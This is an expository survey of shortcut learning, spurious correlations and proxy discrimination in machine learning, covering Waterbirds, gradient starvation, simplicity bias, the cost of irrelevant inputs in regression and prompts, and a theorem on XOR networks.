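# Shortcut Learning, Spurious Correlations and Proxy Discrimination in Machine Learning

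## Shortcuts, spurious correlations and proxies

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model bases its predictions on a feature that accompanied the right answer in its training data. The predictions go wrong when the feature and the answer no longer occur together. Proxy discrimination is a separate problem in which a model's decisions about people depend on a feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for race, sex, age or a similar trait. Both problems arise partly because training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the answer. A single feature can cause both, but a model can also have either problem without the other.

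### What training leaves open

In supervised learning, developers give a program a large set of examples. Each example pairs an input x (a photograph, say, or a loan application) with a label y (the kind of bird in the photograph, or whether the borrower repaid). The program searches for a function f that turns inputs into labels. A loss function ℓ scores every prediction, with a small loss where f(x) agrees with y and a large one where it does not. Under *empirical risk minimisation*, the standard method, the program picks the function with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

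(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers then test the chosen function on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training.

The formula contains only predictions and labels, so two functions that make the same predictions on the training examples receive the same score, even if one depends on the bird and the other on the scenery. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number behind the random choices in training. The resulting models did about equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which probe behaviour that held-out data does not cover. Some runs that differed only in the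 seed had picked up different shortcuts. The researchers call such a training procedure underspecified because many models satisfy it equally well and it returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

Sometimes a model can reach the lowest loss only by using the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the photograph, in which case a model that ignored the ink would have made less accurate predictions on the training data. But the model is supposed to help with diagnosis in the clinic, before anyone has drawn the ink, and training it on more photographs of the same kind would not have solved this problem.

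A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the spurious correlation it relies on no longer holds. A *core feature* is one that the task itself ties to the label.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Researchers often study shortcuts on a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all the rest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest, while the remaining 5% of each have the other background. The bird is the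 core feature and the background is the spurious one. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups automatically, lists how many of the 4,795 training photographs fall into each combination:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that labels a photograph "waterbird" whenever it shows water, regardless of the bird, is right on 4,555 of the training photographs (95%) and wrong on the other 240.

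*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped failures from vision, language processing and game-playing under the name of shortcut learning. It classifies decision rules by how widely they work. A rule based on an uninformative feature, such as a patch of brightness found in every picture, does badly even on the training set. An overfitting rule, which memorises individual photographs, works on the training set but fails on new photographs from the same source. The background rule also works on new photographs with the same mix of backgrounds but fails when the mix changes, which makes it a shortcut. The intended rule, which relies on the bird itself, still works when the mix changes.

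An ordinary test score will therefore not reveal the shortcut, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. To measure accuracy on the rare combinations, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the test set. They trained a standard image network by empirical risk minimisation. It classified every training photograph correctly, but on the test set it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

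Average and worst-group accuracy can differ so much because the average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training data, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose little more than a percentage point of average accuracy. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what classifying by background alone would give.

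Larger and newer networks have the same weakness. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP 2, a recent model trained on images paired with text. Its accuracy was 86.9% on average and 70.3% on the worst group. (Their test set gives the four groups equal weight, so the average is not comparable with the older 97.3%.) Removing all the mismatched photographs from the training set lowered worst-group accuracy to 19.4%. A developer who knows which shortcut to look for can fix the problem. Their own method, which trains the network to represent a bird the same way whatever the background, raised worst-group accuracy above 90% in both settings.

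### When is a correlation spurious?

Identifying a spurious feature is simple in Waterbirds because its designers decided in advance that the background should not count. Outside benchmark datasets, someone has to make that decision, and researchers disagree on the criteria.

*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. The survey calls correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shifts. Its preprint, by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), more formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one label in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects to defining the term through weak prediction,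 because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. The objection seems right. When Zaazou and Thomas removed the mismatched photographs, water predicted "waterbird" without exception in training, and the model did far worse on the test set than before. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on whether it holds outside the training data, and its strength in that data does not show this.

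In statistics, by contrast, "spurious" usually means "not causal", which is also different from "unstable". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, but both follow the phase of the moon, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well for as long as it was used.

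Bell and Wang also classified 287 machine-learning papers by their objections to spurious correlations. Only 12 used a causal definition. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not generalise to new data. In 104 it was that the feature was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that its use was harmful, and in 53 that a human would not have used it (many papers made more than one objection). The overlap between "does not generalise" and "is harmful" causes the most trouble for this subject, since a correlation can do harm precisely because it is reliable.

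Relevance depends on what the developer wants. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would treat the background as the relevant feature and the bird as the distraction. The paper also distinguishes correlations introduced by an uneven sample, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds, from correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Its definition counts even the second kind as spurious if it is irrelevant to the task. The narrower definition, which depends on whether the correlation holds up, has the advantage of separating questions about prediction from questions about what a decision-maker ought to use.

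### Protected traits and proxies

A *protected trait* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or morality restricts as a basis for decisions. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means deciding on the basis of the trait, as when a lender refuses applicants because they are women. The EU and the UK call this direct discrimination. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face harms one protected group more than others. It is close to what the EU and the UK call indirect discrimination.

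Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what makes something a proxy. As a working definition, a *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected trait and can take its place in a decision. A feature's *proxy capacity* is how well someone could recover the trait from it. *Proxy use* requires the model's output to depend causally on a feature with proxy capacity. For example, an applicant's postcode may reveal a good deal about race, and so have high proxy capacity, even if a particular model does not use it.

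Geirhos and colleagues link some, but not all, problems of unfair automated decisions to shortcut learning. One example is a tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions to pick out strong job candidates from their résumés. The tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help because it could infer gender from other entries, such as the names of women's colleges.

### Four cases

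Whether a feature supports a shortcut and whether it is a proxy are independent questions, which gives four combinations:

| Feature | Does its link to the label hold beyond the training data? | Does it carry information about a protected trait? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's marker on an X-ray, used to predict pneumonia | No | No | Shortcut, no proxy |
| A postcode that goes on predicting loan repayment | Yes | Yes | Proxy, no shortcut |
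| Visible signs of a patient's sex, where sex tracks the disease only in the training sample | No | Yes | Both |
| Clouding of the lung, used to predict pneumonia | Yes | No, if it is equally common in every group | Neither |

Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case in which a pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and then relied on how common pneumonia was there.

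A group trait can serve as a shortcut in the same way as the token. In a second experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men, so being male was strong evidence of dark hair. The network's accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour.

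A feature's place in the table depends on the population as well as the feature. If one of the hospitals mainly serves a single ethnic group, its token carries information about ethnicity, so the shortcut is also a proxy. If pneumonia is more common among older people, clouding of the lung carries some information about age. Few features are likely to carry no such information, so in practice the distinctions in the right-hand columns are matters of degree.

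Better generalisation can remove a shortcut but leave a stable proxy such as the postcode in place, so someone who takes a purely technical view of the problem will miss the proxy. Suppose the postcode predicts repayment as well next year as it did last year, and as well in new cities as in old ones. The lender's model will then stay accurate when a developer tests it on a new city. Even if the developer trains the model to use only features whose link to repayment is the same in every city, the postcode will qualify. The same training would have removed the hospital token, because its link to pneumonia changes from one hospital to the next.

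Worst-group accuracy is also not enough, even when the evaluator forms the groups by race instead of by background. Suppose that 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of 100 in another. A model that correctly predicted who would repay would be 100% accurate in both groups, and the lender would approve 80 applicants from one and 60 from the other. The accuracy figures don't establish whether that difference is lawful or fair.

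*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* is more optimistic. It accepts that people may object to a true correlation and to a shortcut for different reasons, but it considers the technical differences small, so methods for removing shortcuts could also reduce bias. This is plausible when a developer names the unwanted feature and suppresses it, since the procedure is much the same for an image background and a postcode. However, suppressing a shortcut should improve accuracy in use, while suppressing a stable proxy will often lower it. A method that finds unwanted features by searching for correlations that fail in new settings will also miss the postcode, because its correlation is stable.

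## Do trained models ignore inputs that carry no information?

The postcode in the lender's data helped to predict repayment, so training rewarded the model for using it. Many models trained on a finite sample also give some weight to useless inputs, though with unlimited data a well-trained model would largely ignore them. A lender that leaves applicants' sex in the data therefore can't rely on training to discard it wherever it has no bearing on repayment. How much harm the extra weight does depends on the kind of model.

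### The ideal case

An *uninformative input* is one that adds nothing to the prediction of the label for someone who already knows the other inputs. Write z for the input in doubt, x for the other inputs and y for the label. If the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label, the best possible prediction is the average label among all cases with the same inputs, E[y | x, z]. When z is uninformative, this average does not vary with z:

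E[y | x, z] = E[y | x]

A sufficiently flexible training method will come close to these averages as the data grows, so its predictions will stop depending on z.

The one exception is an exact copy of a useful input, such as a borrower's income in euros next to the same income in dollars. The copy also meets the definition of "uninformative", but a model could rely entirely on it and predict just as well.

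### The cost of a finite sample

Linear regression by least squares allows an exact calculation of what useless inputs cost. Suppose the label is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise with variance s², and the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Least squares picks the weights that give the smallest total squared error on n training examples. Its excess error is the expected squared gap, on a new case, between its prediction and the one that the true weights would give. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof that, when n is greater than d + 1,

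excess error = s² · d / (n − d − 1)

The proof starts with a fixed table X of training inputs. Label noise gives the estimated weights a random error with covariance s²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Averaged over training tables, (XᵀX)⁻¹ equals Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. To convert weight error into prediction error, we multiply by Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹ and leaves s²/(n − d − 1) for each of the d inputs.

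| Number of inputs (d) | Excess error, n = 1,000 | Excess error, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% of the noise variance | 0.01% |
| 100 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 100% | 0.5% |

The true weights do not appear in the formula, so an input whose true weight is zero adds as much error as one that matters. If only 10 of 500 inputs are relevant to the label, the other 490 raise the excess error from 1% to 100% of the noise variance. If the inputs are independent and on a common scale, the weight on a useless one is typically only about 0.045 noise standard deviations from zero, but 490 such errors add up. A single useless input does almost no harm to accuracy, but its weight will still not be exactly zero. If that input were sex, two applicants who differed only in sex would receive slightly different predictions.

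*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that the error the formula gives for Gaussian inputs would be at most slightly smaller with other inputs, and that no other method can guarantee a smaller error for all possible true weights. A method can do better only by assuming something about the weights, for instance that most of them are zero.

### Why the kind of model matters

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, compared two ways of penalising large weights in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no labels. The L1 penalty adds up the weights' absolute values and tends to set many weights to exactly zero, while the L2 penalty adds up their squares and only shrinks them. Ng trained a model with each penalty on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which was relevant. As the number of inputs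 grew, the L1 model's error rate stayed low, while the L2 model's rose quickly towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Ng's explanation is that the L2 version is *rotationally invariant*, meaning that its predictions stay the same when the training and test data undergo the same rotation. In a table with columns for age and income on a common scale, for example, a 45-degree rotation replaces the columns with two mixtures, one proportional to age plus income and the other to their difference. Because a rotationally invariant method predicts equally well from these mixtures, it doesn't benefit from age having its own column. To isolate one relevant input, it must find the right direction among all the directions in a d-dimensional space, whereas a method that treats columns separately only has to pick the right column.

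Ng proves that for any rotationally invariant method, there is a problem with a single relevant input on which the number of training examples needed grows at least in proportion to d, the number of inputs. A good method for selecting inputs needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of d. Going from 10 inputs to 1,000 multiplies the first number by at least 100 and the second by about 3. Ng's result describes the worst case, so it can't be used to predict how much irrelevant inputs hurt learning on a typical dataset. It applies to ordinary neural networks with the usual kind of random starting weights, but not to decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time ("is income above 30,000?").

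Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, looked for the effect in real tables. They compiled 45 datasets, on subjects from house prices to credit, and limited the training sets in their main comparison to 10,000 examples. Ensembles of decision trees beat neural networks however long the researchers tuned both. To find out why, they ranked the columns of each classification dataset by usefulness to one such ensemble and removed the least useful first. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees, lost little accuracy even with half the columns gone. Trees trained only on the removed columns did poorly, which suggests that most of those columns were uninformative rather than duplicates of the columns that were kept.

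Removing these columns narrowed the gap between plain neural networks and the other models, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. When the researchers then rotated the data, the plain network did about as well as before, but every other model got worse, and neural networks overtook the trees. The other models lost less when the researchers dropped the least useful half of the columns before rotating, which supports Ng's link between rotation and useless inputs.

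Some neural networks do not share this weakness. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, added random columns to 12 datasets, some larger than those in the earlier study. The added columns again reduced a plain network's performance more than that of boosted trees. On a dataset of eye movements, the plain network classified 53.8% of cases correctly when half the columns were noise and 50.2% when three quarters were. Keeping only the columns that a boosted-tree program ranked highest raised the first figure to 59.0%. But FT-Transformer, a network that converts each column into a separate vector before combining them, was about as robust as the boosted trees. The separate vectors break rotational invariance, and the researchers suggest that the network's attention mechanism, which controls how much each column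 contributes, can filter out uninformative columns.

A network's earlier training also matters. *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced a transformer of the same name, trained once on about nine million artificial datasets. Given a small table of labelled examples and some new cases, it predicts the missing labels without further training. Hollmann and colleagues tested it with useless columns, which they made by copying real ones and shuffling the values between rows. TabPFN and a plain network both got worse, while boosted trees performed about as well as before. Hollmann and colleagues attributed TabPFN's decline to its partial rotational invariance and to its artificial training data, which had not been designed to include many uninformative columns.

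In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) found no such decline in a later version, whose developers had deliberately included uninformative columns in the artificial data. Hu and Ghelichi gave it 1,500 training rows with two informative columns and increased the total number of columns from 4 to 512. Its ability to rank positive cases above negative ones stayed high and stable, and it always gave the two informative columns the most attention. By the formula above, least squares with 1,500 rows and 512 columns would have an excess error of about 52% of the noise variance. The model's result is encouraging, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Hu and Ghelichi used only synthetic data and ran no other model on it, so it is hard to tell how demanding their test was.

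Their next experiment is more relevant to proxies. They replaced up to 128 of the random columns with nonlinear transformations of the two informative ones. The transformed columns added no information, but the model, which had learned to ignore noise, still spread its attention across them. Occasionally one of them displaced an original from the top two. Accuracy did not suffer.

### Irrelevant text in prompts

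A language model's input is the whole prompt, so a sentence irrelevant to the question is an uninformative input. The least-squares formula does not apply here, because the model does not estimate a separate weight for that sentence. A more likely problem is that training rewards the model for using whatever comes before the question, because earlier text usually helps to predict later text.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced how irrelevant text lowers accuracy inside five open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. In their running example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1. This cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third of their previous value against any word whose score stays the same. A small set of attention heads, components that move information from one position in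 the text to another, shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. The score for the correct answer fell mainly because these heads then drew less information from the question. Blocking about ten heads per model from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

Larger models hide the problem better. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long strings of meaningless pseudo-words before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it, and subtracted the variation that chance alone would produce. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

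| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Average size of change per question | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 points | 2.4 points | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Average accuracy barely moved for most models because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so a stable average does not show that a particular application is unaffected. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words (a token is a word or part of one) had a noticeable effect. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation was zero, so a developer could not identify the risky questions by reading them.

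Meaningless text is a mild test of whether a model ignores uninformative input. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 benchmarks with several kinds of added material. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with distractors written to resemble the task. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions. The paper's text attributes a fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ to random distractors, but its table lists that figure under the distractors written to resemble the task. Random documents lowered the BBQ score only to 90.0%, and random chat history lowered it to 84.0%.

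*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but was not needed for the solution. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The models' answers still followed from their written reasoning, so a reader checking only for consistency would not have noticed anything wrong.

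The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning before answering, the loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Akimitsu detected no protection, as models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9. But Akimitsu compared different models, and only five had no reasoning mode, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The kind of distraction probably matters too. With GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, Zhang and colleagues saw few of the calculation errors that the pseudo-words had caused at lower settings, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule, which are the mistakes that a relevant-looking passage is likely to cause.

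Telling a model to ignore irrelevant material does not reliably work. *EXCISE* (2026), a paper on medical exam questions, reports that a model can call a distracting sentence irrelevant and still use it as a clue.

### Protected traits usually carry information

Everything so far concerns inputs with no bearing on the label, and a protected trait rarely meets that condition. The label would have to be equally common in each group among people who are alike in every other recorded respect. A lender's records may leave out savings, family wealth or job security. If these affect repayment and differ between groups, the trait carries information about them. Labels may also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the applicants, as when they record a biased manager's judgements.

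A small calculation shows how much using the trait can improve predictions. Suppose that, among applicants with the same recorded details, 80% of one group and 60% of another equally large group repay. A model that ignores the group will predict 70% for everyone. Its predictions are then off by 10 percentage points in each group, which adds 0.1², or 0.01, to its average squared error. Using the group removes that error but requires the model to estimate one more weight. With 1,000 examples and ten other inputs, the least-squares formula implies that estimating this weight adds about 0.0002 to the squared error, about a fiftieth of what using the group removes. (This is a rough guide, since repayment is a yes-or-no outcome and group membership is not Gaussian.) More data reduces the added error further and leaves the gain unchanged, so the best predictor uses group membership, though it would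 ignore a column of random numbers.

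## Why training favours the easier feature

Training rewards a model for using group membership when that improves predictions, but it can also produce a model that relies on the worse of two features. Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The early steps mostly strengthen whichever feature lowers the loss quickly, even if another would eventually lower it further. A simple model can correct this with more training. Larger networks often don't, because the early feature soon fits most of the examples, which leaves little error to learn from, and the network can memorise the remaining examples.

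### A worked example

Suppose every label is +1 or −1 and a linear model has two input features. The core feature has size 1, and its sign always matches the label. The spurious feature has size 3, and its sign matches the label in 90% of examples. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the score's sign. An example's *margin* m is its label times its score, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Training minimises the average logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)).

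Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average, over all examples, of

label × feature × 1/(1 + e^m)

Both weights start at zero, so every margin is zero and the last factor is ½ for every example. Each weight's first update is therefore proportional to the average of label times feature, which is 1 for the core feature and (0.9 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 2.4 for the spurious one. After one step, the spurious weight is 2.4 times the core weight. Because the spurious feature is also three times as large, it contributes 7.2 times as much to the score. The model now misclassifies every exception, although the core feature alone would be enough to classify every example correctly.

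A feature's size scales both its gradient and its contribution to the score. If both features had size 1, the first step would have favoured the core feature by 1 to 0.8. Developers often put the columns of a table on a common scale, which would prevent the problem here, but a photograph has no separate background column to rescale.

With a learning rate (the factor that sets the length of each step) of 0.1, training continues as follows:

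| Steps | Core feature's contribution | Spurious feature's contribution | Margin on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.51 | −1.21 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1.68 | −0.76 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 1.45 | +0.03 |

A developer who stopped training after 50 steps would have a model that is 90% accurate but wrong on every exception. After about 100 steps, the model gets everything right. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) cites a theorem that explains this improvement. If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the *max-margin* rule, which makes the smallest margin on any training example as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. In the example, that rule uses only the core feature, because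 any weight on the spurious feature lowers the margin on the exceptions.

The recovery depends on the exceptions. If the spurious feature agreed with the label every time, its weight would stay at three times the core weight, and it would contribute nine times as much to the score as the core feature, however long training lasted. The recovery also depends on the core feature being noise-free and easy to extract, and on the model having no other way to fit the exceptions. These conditions rarely hold for real networks.

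### Gradient starvation

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) in the update shrinks as an example's margin grows. By step 50, the ordinary examples have a margin of about 2.6, and each changes the weights about a seventh as much as it did at the start. These examples also contain the core feature, but the model now learns little from them. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. When the network learns one feature early, that removes most of the error from which the network could have learned others.

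In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two classes and two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is a good approximation only for very wide networks.

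They also showed the effect in a small experiment, training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate and drew a boundary very close to the points. It still ignored the vertical coordinate when the researchers trained it for longer, switched to another optimiser or added standard regularisation.

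In their best-known test, the network had to classify handwritten digits as below five or not. A random quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels correctly. Colour matched the label for 90% of the images in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test data. The standard network's test accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. The gap shows how much useful information about shape the standard network left unused, but it doesn't show that training favours an easy feature over a more predictive one, because colour was the better predictor in the training data.

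Results on the celebrity photographs from the hair-colour task give stronger evidence that the training data already contains the information the model needs. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. After some tuning, accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2% with the same training photographs.

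They compare the problem to learning from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network that learns to follow the arrows reaches zero loss, so nothing in training pushes it to learn chess itself. They also accept that starvation can be useful, because ignoring the weaker features protects the network from overfitting if the strong feature remains reliable.

### Simplicity and availability

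In the worked example, the spurious feature was easier to learn because it was larger. A feature can also be easier to learn because the rule for using it is simpler. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes using that feature. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands, it needs six.

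"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" proves that a network with one hidden layer can rely almost entirely on the simpler of two features, even when both predict the label perfectly. A single threshold on the simpler feature separates the classes, while the other feature has three bands that alternate between the classes. During training, the network's weights on the three-band feature barely change from their random starting values. In experiments, a network with 2,000 hidden units relied on a single simple feature and made no use of 249 complex ones.

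The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten zero to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten one to a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their predictions, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

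In these tests the simple feature predicted the labels as well as the complex ones did. In another test, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of many seven-band features could predict all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex features from the same number of examples and reached 100%. Tuning the learning rate and other training settings did not change the result. The bias can therefore lower accuracy even on data like the training data.

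Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to expose the bias, and few real tasks offer such a clear choice between features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) made the theory less dependent on such datasets by defining features more generally and showing that the bias occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability*. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input, which depends on its size and the complexity of the transformation that encodes it. The researchers generated data with a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a second feature that was less predictive but more available.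 They measured the bias by comparing each network's reliance on the second feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier. This is a fairer test than checking whether the network used the feature, since an optimal classifier would also give it some weight.

With enough extra availability, the networks preferred the less predictive feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear models had very little. (The linear model in the worked example also ended up with the right feature, despite its bad start.) The researchers proved a matching result for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. Write a for a feature's availability and μ for a quantity that increases with its predictivity. A linear network shows no bias towards availability. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is more sensitive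 to a more available feature 1 than to feature 2 whenever

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

By this formula, training favours a feature that is right 85% of the time over one that is right 90% of the time once the first is about 1.24 times as available. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size in practice.

Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of availability in images by training a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network favoured the larger shape's colour even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. The researchers then varied how often the background matched the bird in photographs from Waterbirds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched photographs fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on those photographs,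 which supports the idea that backgrounds influence the network so much partly because they fill most of the picture.

Predictivity and availability are somewhat related in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which uses its own measure of availability, found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased.

### A theorem about XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network throughout training and prove that it learns a shortcut. Unlike the earlier proofs based on very wide networks, theirs does not replace the network with a linear approximation.

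Each example in their setting has d inputs, all equal to +1 or −1, so every input has the same magnitude. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third input is spurious. It agrees with the label in most examples and disagrees in a fraction λ of them. The remaining inputs are random noise.

Neither of the first two inputs helps predict the label by itself, so the average of the label times the input is 0 for both. For the third input it is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if one example in ten is an exception. A linear model would therefore start by using only the spurious input, and it could never learn XOR. A network with one hidden layer can represent XOR with four hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar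 train all these weights together by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which bases each step on a fresh batch of examples. Earlier work had shown that, without a spurious input, such a network learns XOR from only slightly more than d examples (d times a power of log d).

The theorem assumes that the starting weights are small, the batches are large, and the fraction of exceptions λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs grows. After about as many steps as it would take to learn XOR without the spurious input, the network's accuracy is, with high probability,

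- at least 1 − d^(−C) where the spurious input agrees with the label, and
- at most d^(−C) where it disagrees,

for some large constant C. When d is large, the network gets nearly every exception wrong. Guessing would have got half of them right.

The proof divides training into stages. In the first, very short stage, gradient descent gives each hidden unit's weight on the spurious input the same sign as its output weight. From then on, every unit pushes the score in the direction of the spurious input. The weight on the spurious input then grows exponentially, because each increase is proportional to its current size. The weights that encode XOR can also grow exponentially, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they are far behind even though nothing is blocking them yet.

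The suppression comes in the last and longest stage. By now the network's predictions follow the spurious input, so ordinary examples have a positive margin, on average γ, and exceptions have a margin of about −γ. The growth rate of the spurious weight is roughly proportional to

1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

The middle of this stage looks like the worked example at step 50. Ordinary examples already have a large margin, so they change the weights very little. The growth rate of the XOR weights includes a factor of e^(−γ), so it drops sharply as the spurious feature gets stronger. The exceptions still produce large errors, but there are too few of them to offset this drop. As long as λ is smaller than about e^(−γ), the spurious weight keeps growing and suppresses the growth of the XOR weights further.

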